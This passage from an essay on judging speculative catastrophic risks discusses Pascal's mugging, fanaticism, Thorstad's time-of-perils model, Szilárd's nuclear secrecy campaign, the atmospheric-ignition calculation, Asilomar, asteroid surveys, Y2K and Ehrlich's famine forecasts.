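The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give it for a collider. If the reader in the example had put it at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk would have stayed at one in a billion. So the formula can't turn an arbitrary fear into a serious risk. For example, there is no known way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to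 do so.

The essay also applies its argument to itself, concluding that even with a 90% chance that the method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million. Karnofsky objected to this passage in his exchange with Ord because a 90% discount only divides a figure by ten, and he thought very rough estimates should be cut by much more. They agreed that an extreme figure should move towards what one would otherwise expect, but disagreed about what that was.

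### Pascal's mugging

Very large stakes create a further problem. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal values the money in his wallet at one, so he hands over the wallet. However low a probability Pascal had named, the mugger could have promised enough days to make up for it.

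Karnofsky's method protects Pascal because it gives bigger promises less weight. If an estimate of X has an error as large as X itself, the formula reduces it to X ÷ (X² + 1), so a promise of 10 units is worth about 0.1 and a promise of 1,000 about 0.001. But this result depends on the normal prior that Ord rejected. Other philosophers would ignore probabilities below some threshold, and many economists put an upper limit on how much any outcome can count.

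Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good is always better than a modest good that is certain. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are worse, although most people find the view absurd. Someone could be offered a series of trades, each of which reduces the chance of a prize by 1% of its current level and makes the prize a thousand times larger. Each trade looks good, but after 2,000 of them the chance is about one in 500 million. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, someone who rejects fanaticism must either turn down one of these attractive trades or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

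Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns events that nobody can now affect. If there is a limit to how much total value can count, extra happy lives add less to a world that has already had many. Whether to fund a risky project today could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended this argument against two critics. He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

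A 1% probability of danger is too high to count as a Pascalian case. Engineers would close a bridge that had a 1% chance of collapsing this year, and nobody would call them fanatical. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this reply about AI, where worried people give probabilities that are far from tiny.

One person's effect on a 1% risk may still be tiny. The billion-dollar programme from the first section cut a 1% risk of 100 million deaths to 0.9%. A donor who gives $1,000 pays for a millionth of the programme and, if the benefits are proportional, lowers the probability of disaster by one in a billion. The donation almost certainly changes nothing. Yet a million such donors would pay for the whole reduction, which is an ordinary aim for public policy. If each of them refused because their own effect was too small to matter, nobody would fund the programme.

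Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, compares such choices to voting. A voter slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, rather than giving a hopeless candidate a slim chance, and work on existential risk also makes a small difference to a middling probability. Tarsney doesn't think this makes the choice comfortable. Bostrom himself once valued a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point above a billion human lives, and Tarsney expects people to find that as fanatical as the mugger's offer. But he also shows that a general rule against such trades conflicts with very plausible principles, including that a person's preferences shouldn't be circular. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism may have no settled preference in these cases, instead of always choosing the safe option.

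In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows how easily someone can abuse figures like Bostrom's. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is making a deadly disease, and that £2, the price of a pint, would keep the only vaccine laboratory open. The descendant gives the plot a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and the claim about the £2 a one-in-a-million chance of being true. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, giving the £2 would save an expected ten lives.

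The donor's effect is a million times more probable than the pint's, but the better reason to prefer the donation is that somebody can check whether a billion dollars spent on the programme would really reduce the risk by a tenth. Nothing in the story about the pint can be checked, and its expected value rests entirely on the number of future lives.

### Does a more dangerous world make safety work more valuable?

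Balfour's Pascal makes one good objection, which is that even if the pint prevented this disaster, something else would probably wipe out humanity later. A 99% chance of that would reduce the expected benefit from ten lives to a tenth of a life. Thorstad (2022) generalizes this point in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model first developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

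The simplest version assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

A programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* whether the risk is 20% or 2%. With a 20% risk, it adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5*v* because the next disaster will probably come soon. With a 2% risk, it adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50*v*. If the programme instead removes one full percentage point in both cases, it is worth a tenth as much in the more dangerous world. In this model, a higher estimate of risk therefore either makes no difference to the value of the work or reduces it, although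 people often cite high estimates to show that their work is urgent.

The result changes if the danger soon passes. The table assumes that the risk is 20% a century during a dangerous period and much lower afterwards. It gives Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
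|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Claims of astronomical value therefore need a short dangerous period followed by a very safe one. Thorstad doubts that this will happen. If new technology makes the present dangerous, later technology may be worse. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the risk this century at one in ten thousand from all natural causes and one in six overall. Thorstad leaves aside Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, so his case for doubting a safer future is incomplete.

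His argument also addresses only the claim that the distant future makes reducing existential risk worth vastly more than any other good work. The expected 100,000 lives saved by the billion-dollar programme do not include future generations. Even in the simplest model, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth is worth ten years of everyone's existence. Someone can accept the whole argument and still fund the work if it compares well with other ways to help people alive today.

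### Scenario writers and underwriters

Decision-makers can't wait for a perfect probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice. A more practical question is how to improve a rough estimate.

In December 2025 Carpenter and colleagues proposed a procedure based on the American insurers' terrorism exercises. One group writes a detailed account of a disaster that has never happened, such as a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway by someone with help from AI. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds their figures to those for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and commissions another scenario. A scenario that shows where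 someone could have stopped the attack may also suggest a precaution.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to limit the effect of fear on the estimates. Writers may make an unlikely disaster vivid, but underwriters who didn't help write the scenario can still give it a very low frequency. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if both groups overestimate the danger, an analyst who never considered it could be more accurate.

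They also calculate how much such an analyst would miss. Suppose the underwriters expect a certain disaster once in 200 years, at a cost of $100 billion, which averages $500 million a year. An analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of it unprompted would, on average, leave out $400 million a year. But the calculation measures this shortfall against the underwriters' figure, so it doesn't show that the figure is right. The model allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that these average out to zero, which is one of the main things in doubt for a disaster that nobody has seen.

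More estimates would help if they were independent. In the example of the programme at 1,000 times typical value, an estimate with an error of 3 shrank to a median of about 2. Nine independent estimates of 1,000, each with that error, would have a combined error of 1 and raise the median to about 32. Karnofsky likewise put more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported. Ord and colleagues praised a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider that used this approach for black holes. Its three arguments were that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, which would make them harmless, and that if dangerous ones could exist, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

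Speculative risks rarely have so many separate lines of evidence. Nine underwriters who have all read the same argument about AI-designed weapons will probably share its mistakes, and their agreement is then little stronger evidence than a single estimate.

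## What did early action achieve for nuclear weapons, gene splicing and asteroids?

People who defend early work often cite three cases: Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep the atomic bomb from Germany, the biologists who paused gene splicing in the 1970s, and the astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids. Enough time has passed in each case to assess what the work changed.

### Szilárd's patent

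Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, fled Germany for London in 1933. That autumn he had the idea that some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each reaction could then set off two more, and a large enough piece of the element would release enormous energy. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, and nobody knew of an element that behaved this way.

Szilárd applied for a British patent in June 1934. The War Office declined to keep it secret, according to AI Impacts, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, after he warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The effort required little beyond his time.

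The patent did not describe an atomic bomb, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data. In the patent's main example, carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and emits a single neutron, then beryllium absorbs that neutron and emits another pair. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the chain would never grow, and nobody had shown that such pairs existed. In another example, beryllium turns one neutron into two, but that reaction consumes energy. Szilárd came closest to the truth when he mentioned uranium and thorium in a claim he later removed, but he did not expect their nuclei to split.

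Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 would have had good reason to dismiss the patent. A commenter found this too harsh, because the physicist Ernest Rutherford had suggested neutron pairs as early as 1920. Szilárd himself eventually lost faith in the idea. He later recalled writing to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent, then hearing about nuclear fission before the letter arrived.

Grace's case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could not establish whether Szilárd meant to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but concluded that the patent did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that he favoured the second explanation. A secret military patent would oblige officials to read the proposal closely, and Szilárd hoped that they would then pay for research, but they didn't. The main benefit was what Ord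 calls self-improvement, because Szilárd kept thinking about chain reactions and so saw at once why fission mattered.

### The campaign for secrecy

In January 1939, news of fission reached New York, where Szilárd was now living. A neutron could split a uranium nucleus, and a chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilárd wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilárd by assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

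Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publishing his papers, and leading British physicists promised to support the plan. Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and needed recognition to raise money for research on nuclear power. He also doubted that physicists could circulate papers in four countries without Germany getting them. A news release had wrongly suggested that an American group had already published his team's discovery, so secrecy seemed to have failed already. Weart suggests that Joliot's team might have taken the request more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Niels Bohr rather than from two refugees with little standing.

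In April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilárd had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to withhold another. Turner had predicted that a reactor could produce a new fissile element, later named plutonium. He had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi also kept back his measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to screen American papers on fission, and within weeks it controlled everything American journals printed on the subject. The campaign needed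 almost no money, but Szilárd recognised that withholding papers was a sacrifice for young physicists who were not yet established, and he proposed a fund to compensate them.

### Did secrecy slow the German programme?

Weart thought that withholding Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. German physicists decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. They could have discovered their mistake from Fermi's figure.

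Later research makes this less likely. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reanalysed the wartime measurements. Fermi's team had obtained an absorption figure of 3.0 millibarns (the millibarn is a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron). Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German research, had already predicted the same figure. Walther Bothe then measured 7.5 millibarns in January 1941, partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

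Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurity in its report but still rejected graphite, because Germany could not make purer carbon. The best raw material was petroleum coke from America, and imports had stopped in January 1940. German industry was also desperately short of coke for making steel. The Germans would therefore have learned little from Fermi's figure that they had not predicted or soon found out. Turner's idea would also have been hard to use, because it required a working reactor and Germany never had one.

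This fits Grace's conclusion, in MIRI's summary, that Szilárd probably slowed the German programme in expectation, but that the delay may have made little difference. The programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### The letter to Roosevelt and the American bomb

Szilárd also wanted the United States to investigate the bomb before Germany built one. He arranged for Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter, dated 2 August 1939, and Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the familiar story that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

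Wellerstein told Grace that the letter had much less influence. It led to a modest committee that paid for experiments, and by about 1941 American officials thought a bomb would probably be too difficult to justify the effort. That summer a British committee reported that building one might not be very hard for the United States. The chairman of the American committee failed to pass the report on, so a British emissary took the argument to Vannevar Bush, the official in charge of wartime research, who took over the work and sped it up. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* also credits the British report with significant influence. Wellerstein believes the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter, though he calls this speculation.

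British research had begun partly because of the paper that Joliot refused to withhold. The failure of Szilárd's campaign for secrecy may therefore have done more to start the Manhattan Project than his letter did.

Szilárd also helped build the first reactor, which ran in December 1942. As Park and colleagues describe, he suspected early in 1941 that boron was escaping when chemists burned graphite to test its purity, and he pressed manufacturers for better material. It is hard to say how much time this saved, because a manufacturer trying to improve its electrodes found the unusually pure coke that largely solved the problem, and Bush was the person with the power to turn a small research effort into a $2 billion project.

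Szilárd's efforts to slow Germany's nuclear research and to help the United States build an atomic bomb both made it less likely that Hitler would have the only one. Preventing that was a sensible aim in 1939. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, and its army had already handed its nuclear research to a civilian ministry in 1942. Szilárd probably delayed Germany only slightly. If his help to the United States brought the bomb forward at all, it may have increased the long-term risk from nuclear weapons.

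He and Bush foresaw that danger. During the war Bush lobbied for international control of the bomb because he feared a secret arms race. The idea had wide support, even among military men, but it lost that support when relations with the Soviet Union deteriorated, and the arms race followed despite the warning.

Wellerstein considers the campaign for secrecy to be Szilárd's most important contribution. It gave physicists a system for reviewing sensitive papers, which the government later absorbed into the Manhattan Project. The people who set up the system expected it to be temporary, but nuclear secrecy outlasted the war by decades.

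### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Some of the Manhattan Project's physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and if that fusion released enough energy to heat the air around it, the reaction could spread across the world. Restricted Data reports that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, worried about this at one point, but that several colleagues found persuasive reasons why it could not happen.

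Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the best-known version of the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. The 1946 paper compares the energy fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Even so, the losses were always larger than the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures.

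The calculation took a few physicists a little time, a trivial effort compared with building the bomb, and it could have changed an important decision. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the risk of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 paper gives no probability of disaster, nor any result from which a reader could derive one.

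The physicists could show that the one mechanism they feared would not work, but they acknowledged that the air might burn in some "less simple mode" and called for further research. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the reasoning then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. The Castle Bravo miscalculation shows that such extrapolations can fail.

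Later work strengthened the conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater has.

The calculation did not prevent a disaster, because the air would not have caught fire anyway. Like the $20 million study in the earlier example, it was still worth doing because it cost little and a different answer would have been a reason to stop.

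### The pause in gene splicing

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg described his work on combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people sat up until midnight discussing the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. They had no example of harm, but they feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread tumour genes or a new disease.

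In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that one kind gave bacteria antibiotic-resistance genes that their species did not already carry. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. They also urged caution about inserting DNA from animals themselves, but did not ask researchers to stop.

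About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and journalists, according to Greenfieldboyce (2025) in *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits on genetic engineering*. Alexander Capron, a participant, told Michigan Public (2025) that most of the people there were "worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". The participants agreed to lift part of the ban and replace it with safeguards. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, their two basic principles were that researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment and match it to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

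The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as researchers gained experience and the feared disasters did not occur. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that a December 1978 revision shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions. By the early 1980s, the agency had exempted most routine experiments. The original pause had delayed some experiments by about seven months. The guidelines hindered research more, making some of it slower and more expensive for several years.

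Grace also studied this case. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, the dangers that led to the conference turned out to be "effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time.

On the favourable reading, the biologists were prudent to stop briefly while they knew little, resume with precautions, and drop most of those precautions when nothing went wrong. Many of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists of handling dangerous organisms, so better containment was useful even if the new DNA was harmless. Grace found that the conference appears to have improved general laboratory safety.

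Critics think the alarm over gene splicing was needless. James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against the restrictions. Some microbiologists argued that bacteria must already take up foreign DNA in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they looked. If that argument was strong enough in 1974, the biologists spent years guarding against a danger they could have ruled out with more careful reasoning.

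The pause is easier to defend than the years of restriction that followed. It was short, voluntary and limited to two kinds of experiment, so it would have been worthwhile even if the danger was improbable. The guidelines held back research much more and so needed a stronger justification. Until the end of 1978, they put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to do the research.

Some of what happened after Asilomar might have happened anyway. Laboratories had other reasons to improve their safety practices, and the NIH might have written rules without a conference. Grace thought it plausible that the scientists averted stricter government regulation, but that was a benefit only if such research is better left unregulated. A critique written for the fiftieth anniversary, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, argues that self-regulation won scientists freedom in the short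 run but eventually made the public distrust them.

The biologists achieved the voluntary restraint that Szilárd had sought without success in 1939. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that somewhat resemble AI development, including these two. Such efforts seemed more likely in a small field, and when respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported them. Berg's group included leaders of the field, whereas Szilárd had no job and had to persuade Fermi before he could persuade others.

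### How asteroids became a measurable risk

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found that a layer of clay from the time of the extinction contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico. Three years later astronomers watched the fragments of a comet crash into Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth.

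These discoveries showed that impacts had happened before, and telescopes made it possible to measure the remaining danger. Astronomers can count asteroids, estimate how many they have missed and use well-tested laws of motion to predict the path of each known one. Each new discovery either reveals a threat or leaves one fewer unknown object. Szilárd could not have done a comparable survey to find out how close Germany was to a bomb.

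Measurement also let politicians set targets. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, in a programme known as Spaceguard after a warning system in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. It reached the goal slightly late. In 2005 Congress asked for 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, which proved much harder. NASA's figures for August 2025 imply that astronomers had found about 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre but only 45% of those wider than 140 metres. NASA's annual budget for the work rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, still a small sum for a space agency.

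Finding an asteroid is of limited use if nobody can move it, so NASA spent about $325 million on the DART collision test. The target was Dimorphos, a moon about 160 metres wide that circled a larger asteroid every 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA chose a moon because telescopes on Earth could time its orbit before and after the collision. DART changed the orbital period by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA required for success. Other asteroids may respond differently, depending on what they are made of, and a real deflection would need years of warning.

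The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the warning system's most serious test so far. ATLAS, a NASA-funded telescope network, found it in late December 2024. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) puts its width at about 60 metres. An asteroid that size could devastate a city but is too small to threaten the world. The estimated chance of it hitting Earth in 2032 rose from 1% to 3.1% in mid-February 2025, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. By then the asteroid had prompted the International Asteroid Warning Network's first official threat notice, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

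The odds can rise in this way even when an asteroid is harmless. Suppose astronomers know only that it will pass somewhere within a strip of space 100 Earths wide, with every position equally likely. If the Earth is in the strip, the chance of a collision is 1%. If better observations narrow the strip to 32 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3.1%. Further observations will usually narrow the strip until the Earth falls outside it, and the chance then drops almost to zero.

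For 2024 YR4, that drop came within days. By 20 February astronomers had lowered its rating from 3 to 1 on the Torino scale, which combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. The probability of an Earth impact later fell to one in 20,000, according to EarthSky. A 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained until James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled that out, as NASA reports. The alert was reasonable because the estimates fairly reflected the evidence at the time.

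Astronomers would probably have found far fewer near-Earth asteroids without a programme to look for dangerous ones. The programme hasn't yet had to prevent an impact, but it has shown that nearly all of the largest asteroids pose no foreseeable threat, and it has improved the chance of noticing a smaller one in time.

### Which efforts came before the evidence?

AI Impacts chose its six features to identify the hardest kind of early work. The first two columns below draw on its assessment of Szilárd, and the rest are rough judgements based on the histories above.

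| Feature | Szilárd's patent | Nuclear secrecy | Ignition calculation | Asilomar | Asteroid surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Low scientific concern | Yes | In part | Mostly | No | No |
| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Narrow solution | Mostly | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Low feedback | Yes | Mostly | In part | No | No |
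| Fifteen years or more ahead | Plausibly | Possibly | No | No | Yes |

Only Szilárd's patent fits nearly everything on the list. The bomb came eleven years later, but AI Impacts thinks he may well have expected it to take at least fifteen. He acted before anyone knew of a reaction that could make his idea work, and the patent achieved almost nothing directly. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs even earlier, in a 1914 novel, though AI Impacts can't tell whether he meant it as a warning.

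The campaign for secrecy began only after the discovery of fission. The evidence was incomplete, and Fermi and Bohr doubted that a bomb was likely, but Szilárd could now point to a real reaction, and he began to persuade people. Most American physicists accepted full censorship only when German troops were overrunning France.

The ignition calculation and Asilomar also came before any evidence of harm, but the physicists were planning a particular test, and the biologists already had the technique that worried them. Both groups could study the danger with knowledge they had or could soon get, and in both cases the danger turned out not to exist. Asteroid surveys began after geologists had found strong evidence of a past catastrophe. The surveys were early only in that the next large impact may be thousands of years away.

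The asteroid surveys are good evidence that a government will pay for protection against a rare disaster once scientists can measure the risk, but they are not a success for speculative forecasting. Szilárd's patent is the closer precedent for work on a danger that nobody can yet measure. Its main result was that Szilárd was ready when the evidence arrived.

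## Can an early warning be shown to be wrong?

Szilárd waited less than five years for the discovery of fission. People who warn of other disasters may wait for decades, and critics complain that no amount of time without a disaster will count against their warnings. The complaint draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must rule something out. The prediction that a comet will strike on Tuesday is wrong if no comet strikes that day, but the prediction that a terrible plague will come one day is compatible with anything that happens this year or next.

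A warning can avoid being proved wrong in two ways. If it gives no date, its supporters can always say the disaster is still to come. And if people act on it and nothing happens, they can credit their precautions. The warning about mirror bacteria might never be tested, because if laboratories heed it and never make the bacteria, nobody will find out how dangerous they would have been.

This doesn't make such warnings false. A 1% estimate of a danger's probability is also compatible with every outcome, and it may still be sensible. The charge is more serious against people who are very confident of a disaster and can't name anything that would make them less confident.

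### How much a quiet decade proves

Suppose one person puts the chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at 2% a year, close to the estimate by Marani and colleagues, and another puts it at 0.5%. The probability of ten quiet years is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 on the higher estimate, and 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95 on the lower one.

After a decade without a pandemic, someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should give the higher one a probability of 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.95), or about 46%, only slightly below the original 50%. A pandemic in any one year would be four times as likely on the higher estimate, so it would move even odds to 80:20. Cancelling that change would take about 91 years without a pandemic.

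Years without a disaster count more heavily against a warning that gave a higher risk. If the first person had said 10% a year, ten quiet years would have cut the probability that the estimate was right from 50% to 27%. For very rare disasters, quiet years provide almost no evidence. Ten of them barely help distinguish an annual risk of one in 1,000 from one of one in 10,000. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to record the event that would have settled the question.

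### The Y2K bug

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention looks unnecessary because it leaves no visible disaster. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2026) reports a complaint by Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, that pandemic prevention is hard to fund because its success "is measured by the crisis that never happened". But useless precautions leave no visible disaster either. People have argued for a quarter of a century about whether the Y2K computer bug caused no disaster because the precautions worked or because they were never needed.

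Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. This was a real fault, especially in old payroll and accounting systems. Many experts also predicted that chips in lifts, power stations and aircraft systems would fail, and that the failures would spread from one system to the next. The world spent $300 billion to $500 billion on preparations, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?*, and very little went wrong.

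The best evidence comes from countries that did much less to prepare. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) compares the English-speaking countries, which spent heavily, with countries such as Italy. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In September 1999 a US Senate committee said it was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*). A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Quiggin's *Y2K* recalls that sceptics had predicted few problems even in countries that had done little. Both sides made their predictions before the new year, and the sceptics' prediction was correct.

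Defenders of the spending offered several explanations. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, told USINFO (2000) that developing countries relied less on digital technology. That may be true of very poor countries, but it is hardly true of Italy. Quiggin adds that less advanced industrial countries should have had more of the old code that caused the trouble. The chairman of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). No doubt some were, but a firm could not have hidden a national power cut. In *Y2K Aftermath*, the committee itself called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and mentioned how hard it had been to get accurate information about other countries.

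A better reply is that the countries that prepared protected the others. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies issued their repairs worldwide, so customers in South Korea or Russia benefited from work done elsewhere. This is plausible for standard software, but it fits less well with the official advice at the time that every organisation had to check its own equipment, device by device. Quiggin also asks why, if other countries could rely on those repairs, Australia didn't copy Italy and save most of its estimated A$12 billion.

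The comparison suggests that the last and most exhaustive part of the effort achieved very little. It doesn't prove that all the repairs were a waste, because Italy did work on its most critical systems, and a bank with its own ageing software had to fix or replace it. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that had to keep running and fixed the rest if they failed.

The warning could also be tested before the date itself, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultants Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied nearly twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. That is slightly too strong. If three critical failures had been expected in 1999 and they were independent, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. Gartner's ratio would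 then give five or six in 2000, which is still far short of the collapse of the power grid.

Few people had a reason to point this out. A manager who proposed waiting for failures would get little credit for saving money and might be sued if something broke. Overspending was safer for managers because nobody could show that the spending hadn't prevented failures. Australia's 17-page official account of its programme did not compare costs and benefits.

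### Famine forecasts

Some warnings do have dates. William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a former diplomat, put one in the title of their 1967 book, *Famine 1975!* The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich also doubted that India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. India added more than 150 million by then, and its wheat harvest roughly doubled.

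Ehrlich's forecast was testable, and it failed. New varieties of wheat and rice did much to prevent the famines, but the preparedness paradox doesn't excuse the forecast, because he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs". He remained confident in the larger warning, and in 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was too optimistic about the future.

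In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the total was lower. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

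The bet was a poor test of whether Ehrlich was wrong about population, though people often treat it as proof that he was. Metal prices depend on recessions and cartels as well as on scarcity, and they don't measure hunger. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and found that Ehrlich's side would have won about 61% of the time. The failed famine forecasts are much better evidence against him. In 1995 the two sides discussed another bet but couldn't agree on what to measure. Simon wanted direct measures of human welfare, while Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed environmental trends such as temperature and cropland per person.

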